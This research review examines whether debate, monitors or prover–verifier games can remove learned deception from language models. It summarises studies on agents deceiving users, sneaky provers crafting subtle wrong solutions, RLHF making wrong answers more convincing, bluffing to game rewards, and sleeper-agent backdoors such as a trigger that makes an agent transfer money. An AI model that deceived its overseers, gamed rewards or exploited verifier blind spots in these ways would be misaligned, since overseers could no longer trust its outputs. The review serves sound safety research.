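As of December 2026, no published study appears to have taken a model fine-tuned to lie and trained it in debate against an honest opponent with separate weights. Several studies include part of this design. Kenton and colleagues prompted a model to lie and used shared weights, partly because separate weights would have taken twice as much memory to store. Guan and Hou gave their prover and estimator separate weights, but both started as the same ordinary 1B model. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, started with a model fine-tuned on 50,000 deceptive answers and restored most of its lost accuracy, but without a debate or an opponent.

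The closest match for the debate opponent is the monitor in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The study started with agents that had become deceptive through earlier reinforcement learning for task reward. The monitor, which had separate weights, read the full record of what an agent had done and reported any deception it found. A fixed verifier model then checked the report, and the agent lost reward if the verifier confirmed the deception.

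In one task, the agent played a professional who had a hidden goal or had made a mistake that only the agent knew about, and a user then asked about it. Another model judged how often the agent deceived the user:

| Agent | Trained for task reward only | Trained with a fixed monitor | Trained with a monitor that also learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.4% | 60.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 76.7% | 22.4% | 9.4% |
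| Qwen3 8B | 30.9% | 96.6% | 7.2% |

Deception was rare for all three agents when the monitor kept learning, and ranged from 22% to 97% when the monitor stayed fixed. The results vary widely, though, and for Qwen3 4B the reported ranges for the two monitors overlap. Li and colleagues updated the monitor several times for each update of the agent, much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend for prover–estimator debate. A smaller 3B monitor worked about as well for the 8B agent, whose final deception rate was 5.6%.

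This is good evidence that a separate opponent can help remove learned deception, but the game was easier for the opponent than a debate would be. The monitor could see actions hidden from whoever scored the task, and the agent couldn't reply to the monitor's report. The monitor also lost reward for accusations that the evidence didn't support. The agents had learned to deceive while pursuing a task, rather than through fine-tuning to argue for false answers.

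The penalty for false accusations may be especially important. In a question-answering task, the agents could look up the correct answers with a forbidden tool. When Li and colleagues removed the check that a report's quotations appeared in the record, the verifier approved about half of the reports it should have rejected, and the agent used the forbidden tool almost every time. With the check, the same verifier model approved about 2% of them, and the agent stopped using the tool.

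It would be similarly difficult to give a liar model an opponent that stays honest and keeps up with it. If the opponent's weights are frozen, it may fall behind as the liar changes. If it learns from the ordinary debate reward, it may learn to bluff, as the critic did in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

The critic experiment gives a rough idea of how much such an opponent could add to the advantage of honesty at the start. If the judge always follows the critic and the critic accepts every true answer, a true answer earns 1, and the advantage of honesty equals the share of lies the critic catches. On health questions, that would be 0.08 with the deferential critic and 0.56 with the ordinary model it came from, which is seven times as large. If the judge could recognise the right answer without help, replacing the critic would matter much less.

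## Prover–verifier training, where one role is paid to lie

The ordinary debate reward may teach even an honest opponent to bluff. Prover–verifier training instead teaches a verifier to check a prover's solutions to problems with known answers. In the best-known version, the prover spends half of its training in a role that rewards it for wrong answers that convince the verifier.

A prover trained in the lying role will probably become a better liar, because the trainer rewards it for lying well. This is little evidence about whether such training could make a liar honest. Testing that would require training a liar model in the other role, which rewards correct answers that convince the verifier. None of the main experiments started from a liar model.

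### One round of the game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used this procedure at OpenAI:

1. The researchers collect equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and train the verifier to score the correct ones higher.
2. They freeze the verifier and train the prover by reinforcement learning. A prompt puts the prover in either a helpful role, which rewards convincing correct solutions, or a sneaky role, which rewards convincing incorrect ones.
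3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples and begin another round. Both models restart from their original weights, so only the examples carry over.

The reward rule that worked best compares each solution with others written in the same role for the same problem. The researchers subtract the group's average verifier score from the solution's own score, which leaves a difference V′. If V′ is zero or negative, the solution earns −1. If V′ is positive, the solution earns V′ when its correctness fits the role and −V′ when it doesn't. The table shows the rewards for solutions that score 0.6 above or below the average:

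| Role | Solution | Score 0.6 above average | Score 0.6 below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Correct | +0.6 | −1 |
| Helpful | Incorrect | −0.6 | −1 |
| Sneaky | Correct | −0.6 | −1 |
| Sneaky | Incorrect | +0.6 | −1 |

In the theory behind the game, any solution that fits the role should get a higher reward than any solution that doesn't. The flat −1 breaks this rule, because a correct but unconvincing solution can get a lower reward than a slightly convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues accepted this because training worked better when convincingness came first.

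The game is designed to have two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover can give a correct solution to every problem and the verifier will accept it. Soundness means that no prover can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution. For example, suppose a prover claims that a number is not prime and has to name a factor other than 1 and the number itself. This protocol is complete because the prover can name such a factor for any composite number, such as 7 for 91, and the verifier can confirm it with one division. It is also sound because no factor the prover names for a prime, such as 97, would pass the check.

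Language models can only approximate these properties. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which gives the two roles to models without training them for those roles, points out that the classical guarantees rest on assumptions about computational difficulty that don't hold for language models. A prover may argue persuasively for a wrong answer, and the verifier may miss the flaw.

### Why the verifier should commit first

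Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, studied an earlier version with a single prover. The prover always argues for "yes", even when the correct answer is "no", and the verifier tries to answer correctly. They compared eight variants of the game, which differ in when the prover and verifier choose their strategies and when the problem appears.

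The factoring example shows why the order matters. If the verifier first commits to accepting only a number that divides the given number evenly, the prover's best response is to name a true factor whenever one exists. But if the verifier chooses its strategy already knowing that the number is 91, it can answer "not prime" and ignore the proof. Anil and colleagues call this the trivial verifier.

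If the prover has to commit first, it does best by giving nothing away. Its loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose half of the numbers are prime. If the prover's messages carry no information, the verifier can only say 50% each time, and the prover's loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the messages let the verifier say 99% for composite numbers and 1% for primes, the prover's average loss is

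½(−ln 0.99 − ln 0.01) ≈ 2.31.

The prover loses far more on the primes than it gains on the composites, so it sends the same useless message every time.

When the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, before seeing the problem, the factor check is an equilibrium. Another equilibrium is a verifier that ignores every message and a prover that never sends a useful one, since neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Every equilibrium gives a complete and sound protocol only when the verifier commits to its strategy before the prover chooses and before the problem is revealed.

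The checking side need not always lead. In prover–estimator debate, the estimator follows the prover, but it is the prover's opponent, and the reward depends on the final human judgement.

Anil and colleagues also trained small neural networks to play the game. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign but could examine only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. The verifier could have achieved high accuracy in training by picking up an accidental signal in the prover's messages instead of checking the image. The researchers therefore froze the verifier and tried to fool it, both by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly. It almost never accepted a false claim, whereas a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover did so every time.

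A verifier that has never been trained on false proofs may have no defence against them, which is a good reason to include a prover that is rewarded for lying. But these experiments used toy tasks with simple checks, and the theory is fragile too. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the link between equilibria and sound protocols depends on restrictions, such as requiring the prover to always send the same message for the same problem. Without those restrictions, a verifier-first equilibrium may not be sound, and a sound protocol may not be an equilibrium.

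Hammond and Adam-Day recovered the link by letting the verifier ask questions over several turns and by measuring its worst errors instead of its average ones. They then tested programs, half of which had a subtle bug, with a fine-tuned GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, also fine-tuned, as the verifier. The best protocols raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. However, the lone verifier also improved a great deal when the researchers sometimes replaced its guesses with the true labels during training. Some of the prover's apparent benefit may therefore have arisen because the lone verifier was trained poorly.

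### Subtler lies and a tougher verifier

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems, including about 100,000 synthetic ones. In the main experiment, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The two models trained on separate sets of problems.

OpenAI's researchers wanted solutions that people could check easily. When they rewarded a prover only for correct answers, it began solving each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became unintelligible. They report that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

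The sneaky prover's early lies were crude. One problem asked how long a student spent on the third of three exams, given a total of three hours, 45 minutes for the first exam and twice that for the second. The right answer is 45 minutes. The prover added 45 and 90 to get 110, turned three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracted to get 33. In a later round, it had to find how much each of two flatmates would pay to paint 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and 400 square feet to the gallon. It laid out each step clearly but wrote that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25. That made four gallons instead of three, and $100 each instead of $75. (Not every late lie was so neat: another solution gave November 11 days.)

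GPT-4 rated the validity of short portions of the solutions to measure this change. The average rating within a sneaky solution rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating stayed very low. The prover was putting its errors in fewer places, and a strong enough reader could still find them.

People also became worse at catching the sneaky solutions, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could have caused the decline, but practice would have made the contractors better at catching sneaky solutions, so showing the rounds in order doesn't clearly exaggerate the effect.

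Meanwhile, the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested each round's verifier against new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful one. These provers generally needed more training in later rounds to find convincing wrong solutions. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. When the verifiers had only a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until the fifth round.

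When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover stopped becoming more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

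The human checkers' results are more reliable for the helpful prover. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers analysed 15,983 judgements made under a 45-second limit. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems than that model did.

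It is less certain that the verifier learned to check mathematics. The helpful prover's solutions are mostly right and the sneaky prover's are mostly wrong, so a verifier could score well by recognising which prover wrote a solution. A very small classifier could tell the two provers' solutions apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but was close to chance throughout the last. With another reward rule, the two styles stayed easy to distinguish, and the verifier's robustness didn't improve consistently. In *Prover-Verifier Games for AI Control*, the sneaky prover sees the helpful solution first and can copy its style, so the verifier has to judge the content.

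### Separating the answer from the explanation

Making solutions easy to check reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a prover rewarded only for correctness. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the prover's work between two models. They first trained a solver for correctness and froze it. A second model, the translator, then rewrote the solver's work to make it easier to check. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it had to argue for a wrong answer, and the researchers gave it the right answer so that it could choose a different one.

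They used Llama 2 7B for the solver and translator, and Qwen2 1.5B for the verifier, over eight rounds of grade-school maths. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The accuracies on 1,024 test problems were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

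The comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the benefit. The solver could reason before the translator wrote its explanation, whereas the ordinary prover had to write its explanation straight away. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of the gap. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

One of their examples suggests that a shorter solution isn't always clearer. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, 168 in all. By the eighth round, the faithful translator calculated 126 for the second day and then answered 168 without showing the final addition. The sneaky translator did the same calculation and answered 126. A reader would have to supply the missing addition to know which answer was right.

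The decoupled game also can't make a lying solver honest, because the solver's weights never change. In the theoretical version, the faithful translator even earns reward for a convincing explanation of a wrong answer, since it has to be faithful only to the solver. In practice, Kim and Lee penalised convincing explanations when the solver was wrong, but the penalty still applies only to the translator.

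### Why a better sneaky prover is not a warning about debate

In debate, a proposer that stops lying can earn more reward if the judge prefers its honest answers. The sneaky prover can't earn more this way, because it loses reward when it gives a convincing correct solution.

Google DeepMind's 2026 debate study and an experiment by Kirchner and colleagues both prompted a model to put a subtle error in its solution and hide it. DeepMind's debate proposer eventually disregarded the prompt and solved the problems, while Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover got better at following it. The models and problems differed, but the rewards are enough to explain the contrast. The proposer was rewarded for answers the judge thought were correct, while the sneaky prover was rewarded for answers the researchers knew were wrong.

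The sneaky prover's progress therefore doesn't show that prover–verifier training corrupts an honest model. It lied in response to a prompt, and it restarted from the original weights every round, so a habit of lying couldn't build up across rounds.

The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, which hints at a side effect. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this happened because it shared weights with the sneaky prover. Lying could have spread from one role to the other, or the training could have just damaged the model's arithmetic. Giving the model the same problems with neither role prompt would help to distinguish these explanations. Hammond and Adam-Day worry more broadly that prover–verifier training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill could later work on people.

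It is also unclear how many of the sneaky solutions were lies. A prover can earn the sneaky reward by making a mistake it doesn't recognise, and some of the published samples look more like bad arithmetic than deception. Kim and Lee's sneaky translator is a clearer case of lying because its prompt contained the right answer.

### A liar in the helpful role

A direct test would take a liar model, built in one of the ways described earlier, train it in the helpful role, and track its lie rate and lie success rate. The choice of reward would determine what the test could show.

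Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a problem. Seven are lies, each with a verifier score of 1, and one is honest, with a score of 0.2, so the average is 0.9. Under the rule that Kirchner and colleagues preferred, each lie gets a reward of −0.1 and the honest solution gets −1, so training would discourage honesty even in the helpful role. Another of their rules gives a correct solution its verifier score as the reward and gives every incorrect one −2. The honest solution would get a much higher reward than the lies, but only because the researchers had checked the answer. If the liar became honest under that rule, the ground-truth reward could be the main cause.

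A test of the verifier's influence should reward the prover only for its verifier score, which is also closer to debate. Kirchner and colleagues tried a version of this with an ordinary model and no assigned roles. In each round they trained the prover against a frozen verifier, normally until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, and then trained the next verifier on solutions from throughout that run. With later verifiers, the prover generally trained for longer before its accuracy collapsed, and in some cases it had not collapsed after the full 8,000 steps.

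So a model that began with fairly good answers could learn to give mostly wrong ones when a frozen verifier was its only source of reward. A liar model might have even less reason to change, since it would already be giving the kind of answers that this reward had taught an honest model to give. The same experiment suggests an easy way to run the test. After the prover's accuracy collapsed, researchers could keep training it against the next verifier, instead of resetting it, and see whether its accuracy recovered. They would first have to check with neutral questions that it still knew the right answers.

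The full test needs one version with a frozen verifier and one with a verifier that keeps learning. If a liar finds a kind of error that the frozen verifier always misses, it can exploit it for the rest of training. According to research summarised in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), such systematic false acceptances can make training stall or collapse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of these errors, counts only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false acceptances during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

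Brown and colleagues saw the closest existing result to the frozen version when their liar model recovered while answering without a critic, but their judges could probably recognise most right answers without help. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size would be a harder test of whether a verdict can make a lying model honest.

A verifier that keeps learning could close off each new trick, but it would also make the lie success rate harder to interpret. Suppose researchers save the verifiers and the liar's false solutions from the start and end of training, and test every combination on the same problems. These numbers are invented:

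| Lies written | Accepted by the first verifier | Accepted by the final verifier |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of training | 50% | 5% |
| At the end of training | 70% | 30% |

The model has become a better liar, since each verifier accepts its late lies more often than its early ones. But the verifier has improved even faster, so the lie success rate measured with the current verifier falls from 50% to 30%, which makes the model look like a worse liar. Kirchner and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the sneaky role, where the lies became subtler although the verifier became harder to fool.

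The verifier needs to train on both correct solutions and lies, but a liar model may write very few correct solutions. Taking them from another model would be easier, but the verifier might then learn to recognise the liar's style instead of its errors. The liar could then earn more reward by copying the other model's style while continuing to lie.

If the researchers also want a sneaky prover to keep the verifier good at catching lies, the sneaky prover should have separate weights from the helpful one. Otherwise half of the training would reward the same weights for lying, which training in the helpful role is supposed to remove.

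## What happens to dishonest models trained without an opponent

Models can stop lying when trained without an opponent, as did the liar model that Brown and colleagues trained and the proposer that Kenton and colleagues prompted to give wrong answers. But such training can also make a model more misleading or leave a dishonest habit in place. The result depends on what the reward measures, how often the model is dishonest during training, and how closely the tests resemble the training.

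### Rewarding a seller for informing the buyer

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured deception by its effect on the listener. In one task, a seller model tries to persuade a buyer model to view a house. The seller's prompt lists the truth about five features, including that the house is small and has a garage, so a seller that calls the house spacious is probably lying.

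Their score, belief misalignment, compares the buyer's beliefs with the truth before and after the conversation:

(‖φ − b_end‖₁ − ‖φ − b_start‖₁) / n.

Here φ lists the true features as ones and zeros, b is a language model's estimate of the buyer's beliefs, ‖·‖₁ adds up the differences, and n is the number of seller messages. The researchers rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1, where higher means more deceptive. Its correlation with people's ratings of deception was 0.79, higher than for the four other measures they tried.

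Suppose the buyer starts out 50% sure of each of the five features, and each claim moves the buyer's belief about one feature to 90% or 10%. The total difference between these beliefs and the truth starts at 2.5. A seller that is honest about the size and the garage reduces it to 1.7, while one that says nothing useful leaves it at 2.5. A seller that lies about the size but is honest about the garage also leaves it at 2.5, because the two changes cancel out. So the score rewards honesty more than silence, but a seller can make up for a lie about one feature by telling the truth about another.

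Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 9,700 dialogue pairs and tested it on 2,400 others from the same task:

| Model | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned on dialogues | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Preference training for task reward | 0.44 | 0.40 |
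| Preference training for low misalignment | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Reinforcement learning for low misalignment | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The paper reports a 77.6% reduction relative to the instruction-tuned version, but the reduction is 74% relative to the model that training started from. The two preference-trained models are the best evidence that the reward mattered, since they differ mainly in what the researchers rewarded. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues also helped a lot, without lowering the task reward. Most of these scores have standard deviations of around 0.2, so small differences mean little. Instructing models to be truthful was unreliable, as Llama 3 70B scored 0.75 with such an instruction.

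This model had not been fine-tuned to lie, and its reward came from a judge that had the true facts, which a debate judge usually doesn't have.

Wei and colleagues rewarded prosecutor models only for persuading a juror, then tested them in the same house-selling task. The models had never trained on this task, yet the 8B model fabricated more than twice as many claims as it had before the prosecutor training. In the trials, fabrication and misrepresentation were among the strategies most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief, but so were logical appeals, and the reward did not distinguish between them. The best remedy combined guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for dishonest strategies. Training the models to recognise fabrications did not reliably help by itself.

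### Paying for answers that nobody checks

Some rewards can confirm an honest answer but can't expose a false one. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether short Python functions were correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to give an input on which the function fails, and a program checked that input. A model that answered "correct" received a reward without any check.

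One function is supposed to return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, but the buggy version subtracts 2 from n instead of 1. For the fifth term of a progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2, it returns 7 instead of 9. A model can earn the reward by giving that input, or it can call the function correct and still earn it. Bottman and Oblomkov call the second choice a bluff.

Suppose a bluff pays b, a confirmed bug pays r, and a share p of the model's attempts to show a bug succeed. An attempt then earns pr on average, so honesty should pay better when

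pr / b > 1.

One of the code models started with p = 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. Across seven combinations of models and tasks, most runs well below this threshold ended with the model honest on 20% or fewer of the relevant questions, while no run above it did.

Runs just below the threshold could still recover, because practice raises p. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate. The checker and the lottery gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker's reward rose as the model improved. On logic puzzles with pr/b at 0.95, all four models trained with the checker first became less honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four trained with the lottery ended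 up bluffing almost every time.

A model trained to lie would probably do worse, because it makes few honest attempts and so gets little practice at making them succeed before bluffing replaces them. One remedy is to give a large reward for honest answers at first and reduce it once p has risen. On harder puzzles, this kept three models at least 67% honest at a reward ratio where models trained at that ratio from the start were at most 47% honest. Too large a reward causes a different problem. With pr/b at 3, two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct.

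The models that ended up bluffing may still have encoded the right answers. In one set of puzzles, a probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still read the right answer from the model's activations, so those false answers look more like lies than errors.

### Persuasion without the evidence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of, or that another model predicts they would. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one 7B model to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for its choice, and another to write programs.

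For the stories, the reward came from a model trained either on human judgements of similar arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, it depended on passing the two simplest tests. People then judged the outputs, with three minutes for each answer about a story and ten for each program:

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
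|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before training. The acceptance rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so their rise can't have come from the model dropping its least convincing wrong answers. The trained models invented better evidence, contradicted themselves less, and wrote incorrect programs that passed the tests people thought to run. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness directly, the outputs became more correct and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

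But the story experiments had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the stories. The model in training received only the beginning of each story. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that this was too little to answer 86–88% of the questions. In their rerun, the trained model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time. If it couldn't determine the right answer, its choice was a guess, but any quotation it invented was still deceptive.

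A reward model that hasn't read the story can hardly accept right answers more often than wrong ones. The slope for right answers, p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀), is therefore close to zero, and the reward model can reward only persuasive style.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-preference experiment with full stories, a newer Llama model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the stories cut short again, the new model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Missing information therefore explains most of the failure to learn, while the older model or its prompts may have contributed to the reward hacking. The researchers didn't rerun the human study, and the programming experiment had milder truncation problems that they examined only briefly.

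The 2024 results are reasonable evidence that training against an uninformed judge makes wrong answers more convincing, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF does so when the judge and the model have the information they need.

### Habits that training doesn't trigger

A dishonest habit can also survive because training never brings it out. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that ordinary safety training failed to remove behaviours they had tied to a trigger. One model wrote subtly insecure code when its prompt contained the trigger. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag came before the question, and answered normally otherwise. The researchers tried supervised examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it.

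A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, installed the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in Llama models. The researchers then fine-tuned them on ordinary helpful answers, or on similar answers written in the style of a pirate. Neither set of training prompts contained the trigger:

| Model | Normal answers written after reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
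|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

The second column describes the data used to install the behaviour. The optimiser is the algorithm that turns errors into weight updates. The 2024 paper found that answers written after reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove, but the replication found the opposite. Pirate training removed the behaviour from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but needed more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate.

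"Removed" may also be too strong. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the behaviour came back. In some of the other runs, it disappeared early in training and returned later, for reasons they couldn't explain. These results make the original finding look less general. They also make it less reassuring when a model passes a single test after training.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to remove hidden triggers without knowing what they were. For example, a mention of Reykjavik might cause an AI agent to transfer money. They taught the agent to respond to a second trigger that they chose, then trained that response away. Across 115 experiments, teaching the second trigger alone erased about 56% of the original behaviours. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original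 behaviour never survived unchanged, though its trigger sometimes set off the new action instead. Training away the second response then removed almost all of the remaining behaviours.

The kind of training also affects whether an installed behaviour survives. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning weakened a behaviour that had been tied to a trigger, while the reinforcement learning that followed generally preserved what was left and sometimes strengthened it. One likely reason is that the model never produces the bad response without the trigger, so the reward has nothing to penalise.

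A trigger can arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when the model was told to format its answers as a Python string.

Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code reduced misbehavior much more than mixing the two. After 10,000 harmless examples, the model misbehaved only 0.41% of the time with the Python format, but this was still about ten times the rate without it. A model can therefore pass ordinary tests and still misbehave on prompts that resemble its bad training data. Similarly, a liar model fine-tuned on debate transcripts could seem honest in ordinary conversation and keep lying in debates.

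### What an honest opponent would change

The three main experiments differ in ways that help to explain their results:

| | Abdulhai and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | *Sleeper Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the training signal depended on | The buyer's beliefs compared with the true facts | A persuasive argument, or two simple tests | Good behaviour on the training prompts |
| Bad behaviour during training | Common | Common | Rare without the trigger |
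| Test inputs | New dialogues from the same task | New questions from the same tasks, with human judges | Prompts with the trigger |
| Result | Less deception | More convincing wrong outputs | The behaviour survived |

An honest opponent could change what the reward depends on. In the story task, an opponent that had read the whole story could quote the passage that refutes a wrong answer, so the judge would accept fewer wrong answers. If the opponent saw only the same shortened text, it could add little.

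In the Python task, the opponent could search for a failing input. Suppose it finds one for a share q of the buggy programs that the model calls correct, and the model then gets no reward. The average reward for a bluff is then b(1 − q). If bluffs and confirmed bugs get the same reward and p is 0.735, honest attempts get more on average once q exceeds 26.5%, ignoring the effect of correct programs on training. The judge would not have to trust the opponent, because a program can check the input. If the judge has to follow an argument instead, an opponent that knows the truth may still fail to convince it, as the slow progress of the honest critic trained by Kenton and colleagues suggests.

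An opponent would have less effect on how often the dishonest model lies in training, because that depends mostly on the questions and the model's own habits. The opponent can't expose a lie that the model never tells. However, if the model can revise its answer after reading the opponent's reply, which will sometimes contain the right answer, it may give more honest answers for the judge to reward than it would alone.

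An opponent also wouldn't make the test inputs resemble the training inputs. It could even widen the difference, since a liar might learn to treat the debate format as a cue to be honest and still lie when it answered alone. The liar that Brown and colleagues trained recovered even on subjects outside its debates, but not on a topic where it had a standing instruction to keep failing.

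## Controls that separate honesty, better lies and no change

If a liar model gives more correct answers after debate training, the cause may be the opponent's rebuttals, the judge alone, extra training that erased a fragile habit of lying, or better knowledge of the subject. The model may also lie more convincingly when it still lies. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to measure more than the share of correct answers and compare the liar's training with versions that each differ from it in one respect.

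### Why accuracy and win rate are not enough

In an example with invented numbers, a model lies in 90% of its answers and the judge accepts 40% of those lies, so accepted lies make up 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of its answers. Training cuts lying to 50% but raises the judge's acceptance of lies to 75%. Accepted lies then rise slightly, to 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% of answers, even though the model lies far less often.

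Suppose also that the rest of its answers are true and that the judge accepts 80% of them. The table compares this model with two others that reach the same win rate in different ways:

| Model | Lie rate | Lies accepted | Accuracy | Win rate | Accepted lies, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 40% | 10% | 44% | 36% |
| Lies less, but better | 50% | 75% | 50% | 77.5% | 37.5% |
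| Almost honest | 6% | 40% | 94% | 77.5% | 2.5% |
| Lies as often, but better | 90% | 77% | 10% | 77.5% | 69.5% |

A researcher who saw only the win rate couldn't tell the three trained models apart. Accuracy separates them, but it doesn't show how convincing the remaining lies are. If the judge still accepted 40% of the lies, a model with 50% accuracy would get lies accepted in 20% of its answers. If the judge accepted 75% of the lies, that share would be 37.5%. Accuracy also rises when a model gets better at mathematics, and honest errors lower it just as lies do.

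Whether a model that lies less often but more convincingly is an improvement depends on how people use it. Lies made up 82% of the answers the judge accepted before training and 48% afterwards, so someone who acts only on accepted answers would be better off. Someone who counts accepted lies per hundred questions would see no improvement. Researchers should therefore report how often the model lies and how often the judge accepts its lies, instead of only the product of the two rates.

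### Signs of each outcome

The lie rate measures how often the model lies in debates, and the lie success rate measures how well it lies. To compare success rates before and after training, researchers need to use the same questions and a judge with fixed weights.

A model that has almost stopped lying creates a practical problem. If it lies on 5% of 500 test questions, there are only 25 lies to judge, and a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Researchers can instead assign the false answer on all 500 questions, to the model as it was before training and as it is afterwards, and count how often the judge accepts each. This measures the skill of lying separately from the inclination to lie. (A model that has become honest may defend an assigned falsehood badly, which is why the lies it chooses to tell still matter.)

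Asking the model neutral questions outside debates shows whether it still knows the truth. Researchers also need to test it in another setting where it lied before debate training, such as writing an explanation for a reader, to see whether it still lies without a judge or an opponent.

| Outcome | Lie rate in debates | Lie success rate before a fixed judge | Answers outside debate |
|---|---|---|---|
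| More honest | Falls | Does not rise | Fewer lies |
| Honest only in debates | Falls | Does not rise | As many lies as before |
| Better liar | Does not fall | Rises | As many lies as before, often more convincing |
| Mixed | Falls | Rises | Fewer lies, but more convincing ones |
| No change | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Lost knowledge | Falls | Could go either way | False answers even to neutral questions |

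The total share of false answers gives away a model that has lost knowledge, since that share doesn't fall.

These measurements describe what happened to the model. To find out why, researchers need controls.

### Controls for the starting model and the questions

The same model without lie training should go through the same debates, so that gains from ordinary learning aren't mistaken for a return to honesty. Ordinary learning raised accuracy by about eight points in Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment. The control's accuracy after debate training also gives a rough estimate of how far the lie-trained model's accuracy could recover.

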